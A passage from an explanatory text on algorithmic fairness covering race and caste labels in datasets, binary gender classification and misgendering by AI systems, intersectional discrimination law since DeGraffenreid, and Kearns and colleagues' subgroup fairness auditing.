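- 40 are like Ana: they tick only "Hispanic" but look Black to the guards. It flags 20.

| Label used | Share flagged | Gap |
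|---|---|---|
| Ticked box, Black and white | 30% and 10% | 20 points |
| Observed race, Black and white | 38% and 10% | 28 points |
| Ticked box, Black and everyone else | 30% and 21% | 9 points |

The software's decisions are the same in all three rows. Since the guards went by appearance, observed race is the right label here, and the gap is 28 points. The 20-point figure leaves out the people the software flags most often, and the 9-point figure counts them in the comparison group.

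Self-identified race can sometimes be the better measure. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race in the United States. Each showed a different pattern of inequality, but a five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the other four. These outcomes build up over a lifetime and depend on family and neighborhood as well as on how strangers perceive a person's race.

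Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure where possible. Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, did this for fouls in American women's professional basketball. They had human raters classify the players and referees by race, ran photographs through FairFace, a program that predicts race from faces, and also measured skin tone. They found no racial bias among referees before 2007. That year, newspapers reported a study of bias in the men's league, and from then until 2010 players in the women's league were called for fewer fouls when more of the referees were of a different race, and when the referees' skin tone was further from their own. Since a two-valued race label and a continuous measure of color gave the same result, the result is less likely to be an accident of the labeling.

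FairFace's predictions also depend on the race categories available. It classified one referee as white with 94% probability when there were four categories, and as Latino with 62% probability when there were seven.

Even the estimated size of a group can depend on the measure. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) estimate 3.1 million people from ancestry answers alone, but 5.2 million when they also use birthplace, language, family relationships and race.

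### What fairness researchers write down

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, studied how researchers choose their racial categories. Their sample came from the 2018 to 2020 papers at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They kept the 60 full papers that discussed race and whose abstracts mentioned fairness, bias, discrimination or disparities. Abdu read each paper line by line and recorded how it defined racial groups, how it treated multiracial people and what reasons it gave. Only one person did the coding, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed, but simple facts such as which categories a paper used leave little room for judgment.

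Twenty-four of the papers defined no racial categories, and another 12 left race as an abstract variable for others to define. The remaining 24 papers used 14 different sets of categories. The most common set, used in 11 papers, was Black and white. Three papers divided people into white and nonwhite, two into Black and non-Black, and two used skin color. None used the exact categories of the US census, although critics often say that fairness researchers copy official categories.

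Only nine of these 24 papers gave any reason for their choice, and some of the reasons had little to do with race. Friedler and colleagues (2019) reduced race to "white" and "not white" because some of the algorithms they were comparing could handle only two values. Dwork and colleagues (2018) had no protected attributes in their data, so they used the first two-valued column as a substitute. A substitute like this is fine for testing whether an algorithm runs as intended, but not for learning how it would treat any real group.

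Correcting a model's predictions with a two-valued race label can also leave disparities between more specific groups. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting reoffending in which making the average prediction similar for white and nonwhite people did not make it similar across more specific combinations of ethnicity and gender.

Abdu and colleagues want researchers to explain why their categories fit the setting. They don't want everyone to use the same categories, since different harms may call for different ones. Their sample ends in 2020, but Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still saw researchers paying little attention to justifying their choice.

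### Race labels on photographs

The race labels in face datasets often come from someone who looked at the photograph, not from the person in it. Such labels record observed race, meaning the race the labeler perceived at first sight.

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) read the documentation for 92 image databases mentioned across 277 recent papers on facial analysis. Fifteen databases had a race label for every image. For nine of these, the documentation did not describe how the labels were assigned or give a source for the categories. For the other six, it described the process but gave a source for only three.

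Some of the categories are local. The Radboud Faces Database, made in the Netherlands, has two racial groups, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Other categories are old. The documentation of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as "all the major races in the world".

Datasets can also use the same words for different groups of people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this with four datasets that share the labels Black, white, East Asian and South Asian. They trained one image classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn the rules the labelers had followed, and then had all four classify the same faces. On average, each classifier was less accurate on the other three datasets than on its own, although two of them did slightly better on some of the others. The largest average drop was from 90%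 to 72%, and the smallest was about four percentage points.

Khan and Fu measured agreement between the classifiers with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for white. Khan and Fu suspect that agreement was highest for Black faces because the datasets include only a narrow range of them. To test this, they gathered 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region.

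| Region | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| Europe | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| South Asia | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |

The classifiers agreed about Gambians much more than about Ethiopians. This may be because most African Americans have West or Central African ancestors, so datasets with many American photographs would contain few people who look East African. The samples are small (27 to 49 photographs per group) and Khan and Fu picked the images by hand, so the figures are rough, but the differences within each region are large. A company that reduces its error rate for "Black" faces on one of these datasets may not have reduced it much for Ethiopians.

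The classifiers might disagree because the labelers followed different rules, or because each dataset lacks certain kinds of faces. In either case, the label means something different in each dataset. Khan and Fu favor the first explanation. They split each dataset into random thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with one another more than the four original classifiers had, despite having far less training data. But random thirds of one dataset will all lack the same kinds of faces, so the second explanation could also explain this agreement.

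*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which adds race labels to a huge collection of web images, acknowledges more openly than earlier work that no set of race categories can be objectively valid. It offers "race is unclear" as an option, but agreement still differs considerably between categories.

### Where multiracial people end up

Most of these datasets allow one race per person. The FairFace dataset has 108,501 images and seven labels: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Someone with a Black mother and a white father must be given just one of these labels. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) uses the FairFace labels to audit how AI systems associate medical jobs with race and gender.

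The MORPH database, which takes its photographs from public records, contained 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, its creators gave some of them the label that appeared most often and judged others by eye. When they could not guess, for example because someone was of mixed race, they changed the label to "Other".

Of the 24 papers with specific categories in the FAccT sample, only three reported how they handled multiracial people. One used a "mixed" category, one put them under "other" and one left them out. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), which tests whether statistical norms for brain scans are fair across races, also leaves out multiracial people, along with Native Americans, who were too few to form a group. Leaving people out keeps the groups distinct, but then nobody learns how the system treats them.

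A "multi-race" figure may measure overlap between race and ethnicity labels rather than mixed ancestry. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compares characters invented by language models with US labor statistics, which count Hispanic workers both as Hispanic and under their race. To estimate how many workers have more than one label, it adds up the percentages and subtracts 100. If an occupation is 75% white, 13% Black, 7% Asian and 20% Hispanic, the total is 115%, so the "multi-race" share is 15%. According to the paper, most of these workers are Hispanic people who also reported a race, and someone who is both Black and white may not show up in the figure.

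How researchers assign race labels affects whom a typical fairness audit counts as Black. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) compared lending models using the 2021 records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Applicants can report several races, but the study used only the first one in the record. It counted Hispanic applicants as Hispanic whatever their race, and its main graphs compare only Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. A Black Dominican who reports being Hispanic is therefore not counted as Black, and someone who is both Black and white is counted as whichever race comes first.

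The mortgage records have one advantage over the COMPAS file, which is that a separate field shows when the lender judged the applicant's race by appearance or surname. Federal rules require lenders to do this when an applicant declines to answer in person.

### Is race a trait or a relation?

Some critics object to race labels in datasets, however carefully they are assigned. Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that "Black" and "white" are ranks in a hierarchy created by the state and other institutions, and that analysts mistakenly treat them as personal characteristics. Hanna and colleagues apply this argument to the formulas for group fairness. Swapping the labels "Black" and "white" in the formula for demographic parity changes nothing, so a ten-point disadvantage counts the same for either group, regardless of which one the law once kept out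 of schools, jobs and neighborhoods.

If race is a relation between people and institutions, researchers should examine what the institutions do. Hanna and colleagues cite as an example a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 places where police departments used or planned to use software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software may have learned from records police made while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson's team did not need to calculate error rates by race to show that the data was suspect.

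The best reply is that an audit doesn't need a theory of what race is. To find out whether a system makes more errors about people the police see as Black, an auditor needs a label that records that perception. Hanna and colleagues largely accept this. They criticize defining fairness as equal statistics across groups, but they support reporting each group's error rates as a description, provided that the researcher explains the choice of label. Error rates are needed even in their own example, because a history of illegal policing doesn't reveal how much the software harms each group.

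The relational objection is therefore strong against treating a gap as something that race itself causes, or thinking that closing the gap ends the injustice, but weak against measuring the gap. This defense of measurement works only when the label fits the harm, and in most of the papers that Abdu and colleagues read, the researchers gave no reason to think that it did.

### When race is the wrong axis

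Even a well-measured race label can miss the main social division in a country. In India, this is often caste, a hereditary rank that has traditionally determined people's work and whom they could marry. The Indian constitution forbids discrimination by caste. FairFace has a single "Indian" label, so a hiring system could pass every test that uses it while rejecting nearly all Dalits, members of the castes that others once treated as untouchable. Better photographs wouldn't solve this, because people usually infer caste from a surname, a home village or a family's occupation.

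Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), based on 36 interviews and a study of how Indian organizations use algorithms. They argue that the field's usual assumptions about data, groups and legal remedies come from the West and often fail in India.

Adding a caste column would raise the same questions as a race column. The obvious official label is membership of the Scheduled Castes, a government list that covered 16.6% of India's population in the 2011 census. The list includes only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so it excludes a Christian from a Dalit family, even if neighbors and employers treat that person as a Dalit. Someone on the list may have a surname that doesn't reveal their caste, so an employer who discriminates by surname would not identify them. The census has not fully counted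 most other castes since 1931, though the government plans to do so in 2027.

Researchers have begun to test AI systems for caste bias directly. *Indian-BhED* (Khandelwal et al., 2023) tested language models on pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that reversed it. GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-2 preferred the stereotype in 63% to 79% of the caste examples. Most of the models tested showed more bias on Indian stereotypes than on the usual Western ones about gender and race.

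## How do two-valued gender labels treat nonbinary and transgender people?

Race columns in fairness datasets often offer several values, but gender columns mostly offer only two, such as male and female, so a nonbinary person filling in a form may find no value that fits. One of the values does fit a transgender man (a man recorded as female at birth), but software that infers gender from his face may record the wrong one. Someone who transitions after a company creates their record may be unable to change it. If designers add a third value such as "other", it may group people who have little in common except that they didn't fit the first two.

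A third value does nothing for the transgender man, who only needs the software to use an existing value correctly.

### How many people does this affect?

Estimates of how many people are transgender or nonbinary vary with the question and with who answers it. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found in 2022 that 1.6% of US adults were transgender or nonbinary. Among adults under 30 the share was 5.1%, and about three in five of them were nonbinary. The Williams Institute, a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated in 2025 that 0.8% of US adults and 3.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds identified as transgender. About a third of the transgender adults were nonbinary.

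The figures were much lower in Canada's 2021 census, which counted 0.33% of people aged 15 and over as transgender or nonbinary, and 0.79% of those born between 1997 and 2006. One likely reason is that one person often fills in the form for a whole household, and a teenager may not have come out to their parents.

On any of these figures, the group is small enough for a developer to ignore with little effect on a test score. Suppose a classifier must label each of 1,000 faces "male" or "female", and ten of the faces belong to nonbinary people. If it labels 98% of the other 990 correctly, its overall accuracy is 97%, even though it mislabels every nonbinary person.

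### Software that assigns gender to faces

Automatic gender recognition is software that labels people as male or female from photographs or videos. Researchers have proposed using it to choose which advertisements a billboard shows and to alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined how researchers in this area define gender. Keyes reviewed 58 papers, published in seven leading journals and conferences between 1995 and 2017, that either developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general method.

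| Assumption about gender | All 58 papers | 28 papers focused on gender | 30 other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has two values | 94.8% | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| It cannot change | 72.4% | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Physical features determine it | 60.3% | 82.1% | 40% |

Keyes counted implicit assumptions as well as stated ones, so some of the judgments are debatable. The evidence that a paper treated gender as unchangeable was sometimes only a hint, such as one team's remark that a face labeled female probably belonged to a man in a wig. The figure for papers that treated gender as two-valued is more reliable because readers can check which labels a dataset offers.

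Keyes also read 12 papers in which researchers who study how people use technology relied on such software, mostly to analyze social networks. None of the papers mentioned transgender people. One team checked the software against Twitter users who described themselves with words such as "mother" or "guy". It classified 82% of the women and 86% of the men correctly, so it was often wrong even about people whose descriptions of themselves fit one of its two labels.

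In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) reviewed ten commercial image-analysis services and found that every gender classifier among them had only two values. They then collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had attached to their own pictures. The hashtags included #agender, for people without a gender, and #genderqueer, a broad term for people outside the usual categories. They ran the photographs through four services, from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

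| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Range across the four services |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0% | 0% |

The services were wrong about 29.5% of the photographs tagged #transman, about twelve times the error rate for #man. The researchers entered the zeros in the last row without measuring them, because no service could return a correct answer.

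The table only roughly compares transgender people with cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex on their birth record. Many transgender men also use #man, and if the services misclassified some of them, the true gap is larger than the table shows. But people who tag a picture #transman may be documenting an early stage of transition, which could make them harder to classify than transgender men in general.

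Some of the people in the photographs had stated their gender. One agender person wore a T-shirt that read "not cis", but three services classified them as male and Amazon's classified them as female. Cisgender people can also have problems with the software if they don't look typical of their gender. In University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), the lead researcher warns that such systems may reinforce stereotypes about how men and women should look, which affects everyone.

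Several companies have since changed their products. Google's service had no gender category but attached labels such as "woman" to pictures. In 2020 it replaced these with "person". IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial analysis the same year. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender, age and several other attributes from its face-analysis service. Amazon kept its male and female labels, but states in its documentation that they describe a face's appearance and that customers should not use them to determine anyone's gender identity.

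The market has therefore changed since the 2019 accuracy figures, although gender classification has not disappeared. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, still call it a standard feature of commercial systems, but they cite a 2020 paper for this. A developer can also ask a general-purpose AI model to describe a photograph, and the description may include "a man" or "a woman" without a dedicated gender setting.

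### Pronouns and language models

Language software can misgender people too, mainly through pronouns. Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 nonbinary people who were familiar with AI. The respondents tried software that finds names in a text, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and machine translation. For each of the three, more than 84% could think of ways it might harm nonbinary people. They suggested, for example, that a résumé scanner might reject an application because it did not recognize an unusual chosen name as a name.

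Because the survey covered possible harms and all but two of the respondents were white, it is useful as a list of risks but doesn't show how common they are. The answers also show why software can't infer gender from pronouns. Most respondents used "they", but 26.3% used "she", 15.8% used "he", and nearly a third used more than one set. Some nonbinary people go by "she" at work and "they" elsewhere, so a recorded pronoun may be correct in only one setting.

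Dev and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They gave it pairs of sentences in which the first contained a pronoun, as in "Alex went to the hospital for her appointment", and the second had a gap for the matching pronoun. BERT's accuracy was 86.1% for "he", 78.5% for "she", 52.1% for "they" and 0% for the neopronouns (newly coined pronouns) "xe" and "ze". The sample template has "was" after the gap, which suits "he" and "she" but not "they", so grammar may explain part of the lower score for "they".

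BERT failed on neopronouns because they were rare in its training data. In March 2021, English Wikipedia contained over 15 million uses of "he" but only about 4,500 of "xe", most of which referred to an organization called Xe. Most uses of "ze" were a Polish word.

Later researchers built larger tests in which the text states a person's pronouns and the model has to use them. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes one of these, MISGENDERED, which contains more than 3.8 million items. Models in the original test got "he" and "she" right about 75.9% of the time, gender-neutral pronouns 31.0% and neopronouns 7.6%. Newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, did better in the 2025 retest, especially on "they", but were still inconsistent on neopronouns.

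Models also make more pronoun errors when a text mentions more than one person. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports a 2024 experiment by Gautam and colleagues in which adding one sentence about another person cut accuracy by 34%. Human readers made almost no mistakes on the same task. The models' accuracy was again highest for "he", followed by "she", "they" and "xe".

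Language models usually err by falling back on the two familiar genders. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", although GPT-4 and Claude 3 sometimes used "they". All of these experiments predate the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Why the data is missing

Even researchers who reject the two-valued view of gender often have to use it. In *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) define gender as fluid and not limited to two values, but their data allowed only two categories. They compared how visible male and female professors at German universities are in search engines and publication databases. They found more search results for the men, and could learn nothing about nonbinary or transgender professors.

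In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) explain why datasets often lack gender identity and sexual orientation. Sometimes the people who designed a form didn't think to ask, or asking was illegal or dangerous. In countries that punish homosexuality, exposure can lead to torture or murder. They also argue that because these identities can change over time and between settings, some may be impossible to measure. That goes too far if it means that asking is pointless, because people's incomes also change and a dated answer is still useful.

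Demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates across groups, works badly when people choose whether to disclose their group, because those who disclose it may differ from those who don't. For example, if 100 of a bank's 1,000 loan applicants are transgender but only 40 of them tell the bank, those 40 may differ from the other 60.

- The bank approves 540 of the 900 cisgender applicants (60%).
- It approves 24 of the 40 transgender applicants who told it (60%).
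- It approves 21 of the 60 who didn't (35%), perhaps because their credit history is under a former name.

An auditor who relies on the bank's records will see approval rates of 60% for transgender applicants and 58% for everyone else, but the true rates are 45% and 60%.

Predicting the missing labels could expose people who have good reason to keep their identity private. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University trained a model on 35,326 facial images to predict sexual orientation. Critics found serious flaws in the study, but Tomasev and colleagues think future systems could be accurate, especially if they use data on people's online behavior. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that infer an individual's sexual orientation from biometric data such as facial images, but the ban does not mention gender.

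Tomasev and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that need no labels. One such method trains a model to limit its errors on whichever part of the population it serves worst. This could protect transgender people without identifying them, but it could instead protect people with blurry photographs, and the developer might not know which group had benefited.

### Can a gender classifier be fair?

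Keyes argues that more diverse training data cannot fix automatic gender recognition. The software treats gender as something others can assign, whereas transgender people's lives show that people's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others decided. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms". Keyes also doubts that any list of labels could include every nonbinary gender, and concludes that developers should not build these systems.

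The argument applies to software that is meant to detect gender itself and is used without consent, so it doesn't rule out every use. Some transgender people run their own photographs through gender classifiers to find out how strangers are likely to see them, and they have consented. A blind person might want software to describe the people in a room. Those people haven't consented, but the software could describe their appearance without inferring their gender.

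In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) accept most of this criticism. They consider every gender prediction illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. They would still allow predictions for a specific purpose that nothing else can serve, chiefly measuring discrimination against women. They also prefer narrow claims, such as "a recruiter would take this name for a woman's", to claims about what gender someone is.

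Few commercial uses would pass that test. Keyes points out that advertisers use gender to guess what people want to buy, which they can often infer more directly from people's interests. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers who tested commercial services in 2019 wanted companies to replace gender with specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". A photograph can at least show whether such a label is correct. But Dong and Wang observe that a customer can recreate the gender classifier by treating everyone with long hair as a woman.

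Quaresmini and Zanotti propose a compromise. They don't defend gender recognition, but they doubt that a ban is feasible while companies profit from the technology. They want to make it work more like a conversation, in which someone who gets a person's gender wrong can be put right. Their system has four steps:

1. A neural network predicts a gender from a photograph of the user's face.
2. The screen shows the prediction and invites the user to correct it.
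3. The user has five seconds to enter "man", "woman" or "non-binary".
4. A valid answer replaces the prediction. If the user does nothing or enters anything else, the prediction stands.

Quaresmini and Zanotti have built a prototype but published no measurements, so it isn't known how many users would notice a wrong label or correct it in time. The network learned from photographs labeled only male or female, so its first guess about a nonbinary person is always wrong. Users can choose to contribute their photographs and corrections as training data, which should make later versions more accurate. Quaresmini and Zanotti also propose an untested formula in which the system's usefulness is proportional to its accuracy divided by the incompleteness of its list of labels.

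The design leaves several problems unsolved. If a user doesn't respond within five seconds, the software counts that as agreement with its guess, and if a user types "agender", it keeps the label it guessed. It also misgenders people before they can correct it. In a Canadian study that Quaresmini and Zanotti cite, 59% of nonbinary participants said that people misgendered them every day.

Quaresmini and Zanotti consider asking users for their gender instead of guessing it. They reply that corrections could help build more inclusive datasets, and they accept a slower and less automatic system for the sake of fairness. This explains why a guess that people can correct is better than one they can't, but not why the system should guess at all. An app that has to wait for the user anyway could ask an optional question and get the same information without first guessing wrong.

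They also say that nobody should use the label to decide who gets a service or a benefit. Their example is Giggle, an Australian app for women. Its software accepted a transgender woman, Roxanne Tickle, based on a photograph, but a human reviewer later classified her as a man and blocked her. If the label doesn't give access to anything, users have little reason to lie about their gender, but companies also have less reason to want it.

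### Does a third value help?

Adding "nonbinary" to a form that people fill in themselves is an improvement because more of them can answer truthfully, though the benefit depends on how the answer is used. Facebook began to offer dozens of gender options in 2014, but Scheuerman and colleagues note that it kept sorting nonbinary users into two categories for advertisers.

The new value also covers very different people. Some have no gender, some have a gender that changes, and others are partly men or partly women. Dev and colleagues warn that treating them all as a "monolithic third category" is counterproductive, and that the people concerned see it as harmful. An average for such a broad group can mislead. Tomasev and colleagues cite a similar case, in which American laws against employment discrimination raised gay men's hourly wages by 2.7% on average but reduced lesbians' employment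 by 1.7%. Splitting the third value would avoid this, but the resulting groups would often be too small for reliable statistics.

Adding a third value to software that classifies faces mostly replaces one set of errors with another. Nonbinary people have no common appearance, so a model trained to identify them would have to rely on cues such as hair and makeup. It would miss nonbinary people who look conventional and mislabel men who wear eyeliner. The model might learn stereotypes like the one Quaresmini and Zanotti mention in image generators, which often give nonbinary people purple hair.

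Problems also arise because one gender column often serves several purposes. A hospital may need to know how to address a patient and which organs the patient has. For many years, England's health service automatically invited only patients registered as female to cervical screening, so a transgender man who changed his record to male stopped receiving invitations, even if he still needed the test. If he had changed the entry to "nonbinary" instead, the health service would still have had to ask whether he had a cervix to know whether to invite him.

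## Why can a system that passes tests by race and by sex still fail Black women?

An auditor who checks race and gender separately can miss discrimination against people who belong to two groups at once, even when the dataset records both correctly. American courts faced this problem in the 1970s, long before computer scientists did.

### Five women against General Motors

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. Under an agreement with the union, GM laid off its most recently hired workers first. The women argued that this rule perpetuated earlier discrimination. GM had employed almost no Black women until 1970, so hardly any had worked there long enough to avoid being laid off.

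The Eighth Circuit's 1977 ruling on the women's appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, sets out the facts. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. GM kept women of all races off most of the assembly line until May 1970, citing state laws that limited women to nine hours' work a day. It did employ women in the "cushion room", making car seats, but none were Black. GM then hired six Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974, during a recession, it cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs reached back to workers hired in May 1968, so every Black woman in production lost her job.

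The women wanted the trial judge to consider how GM had treated them as Black women. The judge replied that they could allege "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". The judge wrote that combining the two would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended, and would let people invent new protected classes by combining existing ones. The judge rejected the sex claim, partly because GM had employed women before 1964, although these women were white. The race claim was supposed to be merged with another lawsuit against GM, but when the judge in that case refused, the women lost that claim as well.

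The appeals court upheld the outcome in part, but said it did not entirely agree with this reasoning. It relied mainly on a Supreme Court ruling, issued in the meantime, that a genuine seniority system is lawful even if it perpetuates past discrimination. Later accounts often overstate the decision by saying that the appeals court endorsed the refusal to combine race and sex.

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw built the idea of intersectionality on this case and two others. She argued that the judge had used white women's experience to define sex discrimination and Black men's experience to define race discrimination. Under this approach, which she called a "single-axis" framework, the law protects Black women only when their experience matches that of white women or Black men. She compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection,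 where cars can hit someone from any direction or from several at once. A Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both together, or discrimination aimed at Black women in particular. Crenshaw also noticed that courts never objected when white men combined race and sex in claims of reverse discrimination.

Another of her cases shows that combining race and sex can leave a group too small to prove discrimination statistically. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman said her employer had passed her over for promotion. The court would not let her represent all women because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female", so she had to prove her case with statistics about Black women alone. There were so few of them that promoting two would have brought the number of Black women supervisors up to the expected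 level, and the court found the evidence too weak. Algorithm auditors face the same problem when they divide their data into small groups.

#### Combined claims today

Courts have become more willing to hear discrimination claims that combine race and sex, though not consistently. *Lam's Legacy*, a law-review article, traces the change to *Jefferies* (1980), in which a federal appeals court held that an employer can be liable for discriminating against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In *Lam* (1994), another appeals court revived the case of a Vietnamese woman whom a law school had refused to hire. The trial judge had dismissed her case because the school had seriously considered an Asian man and a white woman. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006) agrees with these appeals courts, but it is only guidance,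 and the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the question.

Whether a worker can bring a combined claim also depends on the law they rely on. In *Martin v. Hutson* (2025), the Fifth Circuit rejected a possible combined claim by a Black man because he had brought it under Section 1981, a nineteenth-century law that covers race but not sex. By contrast, California amended its civil-rights laws in 2024 to explicitly cover combinations of traits, according to *Senate Bill 1137*, a summary by the employment-law firm Jackson Lewis.

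*Lam's Legacy* cites figures showing that workers who allege combined discrimination lose 96% of their cases, compared with 73% for those who allege a single kind. Judges' reluctance to combine grounds may explain part of the difference, but some workers with weak cases may also list every ground they can think of.

### Equal by race, equal by sex

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, with 100 in each combination of race and sex, and a system selects 200 of them as follows.

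| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Total | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The system satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex but selects only 30% of Black women and 30% of White men. It can also satisfy equalized odds. Suppose half the people in each combination of race and sex are suitable, and the system selects suitable and unsuitable people within each combination at the same rate. The true and false positive rates are then 50% for each race and each sex, but a suitable Black woman has a 30% chance of being selected, compared with 70% for a suitable Black man.

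In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In their example, a system selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else, so it rejects all Black women but still passes the tests by race and by sex.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model to equalize selection rates by race and by sex but sets no target for Black women, the model may meet both targets by offsetting a low rate for one subgroup with a high rate for another. Kearns and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which several common methods for making models fairer often equalized results on each axis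 but left substantial gaps between subgroups.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

An auditor can check four subgroups by hand, but the number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 complete combinations, and more than 59,000 groups if a group can be defined by only some of the attributes, as "disabled women" is.

Nor can an auditor demand equal treatment for every possible set of people. Any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it made mistakes about, and no developer could fix that without making the system perfect. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to groups that a simple rule can describe. The rule might be a list of attributes, or a weighted score calculated from them. They call their standard subgroup fairness. For every such subgroup *S*:

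P(S) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S)| ≤ γ

In words, the subgroup's share of the population, multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, must not exceed a small number γ (gamma) that the auditor chooses. In the table above, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their rate is 20 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If γ is 0.01, the system fails. To pass, it would have to select between 46% and 54% of Black women. Multiplying by the group's share prevents a chance result among a handful of people from failing the system, but it also allows larger gaps in small groups.

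A second version compares false positive rates, so it counts only people whose true outcome is 0:

P(S, Y = 0) × |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S, Y = 0)| ≤ γ

An auditor can find the subgroup with the largest violation by training a second model to predict the system's decisions from only the protected attributes. In the hiring example, race alone or sex alone predicts the decisions no better than a coin flip. The rule "if the applicant is a Black woman, predict rejection" is correct for 70% of Black women, which exposes the gap.

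Kearns and colleagues proved that this kind of auditing is equivalent to the well-known learning problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance when no perfect rule may exist. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can always solve this problem, even for simple rules. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often succeed in practice, though, and Kearns and colleagues use them for auditing too. An auditor who finds a large gap this way has proof of it, but these methods can also miss gaps.

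#### The learner and the auditor

To train a fair system, Kearns and colleagues set up a contest between two programs, which they call the Learner and the Auditor. One program's gain is always the other's loss. In the simpler version, it works like this:

1. The Learner produces the most accurate classifier it can.
2. The Auditor finds the subgroup with the largest weighted gap.
3. The Learner produces a new classifier, now with a penalty for gaps in the subgroups the Auditor has found so far.
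4. The Auditor searches again, judging the average of all the classifiers to date.

The two programs repeat the last two steps until changing its output would not improve either program's result. This produces a collection of classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Kearns and colleagues proved that a more elaborate version gets close to the most accurate fair solution in a reasonable number of rounds, provided that each program can solve its learning problem. The simpler version has a weaker guarantee but runs faster.

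They tested the method on the Communities and Crime dataset, using 18 protected attributes. It made false positive rates approximately equal across every group that a weighted score could define, and the classifiers were still useful. But each row in that dataset describes an American community rather than a person, so the subgroups were sets of communities. The experiment shows that the method runs on real data with many attributes, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method would protect individual applicants.

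### Scores that are accurate for every group

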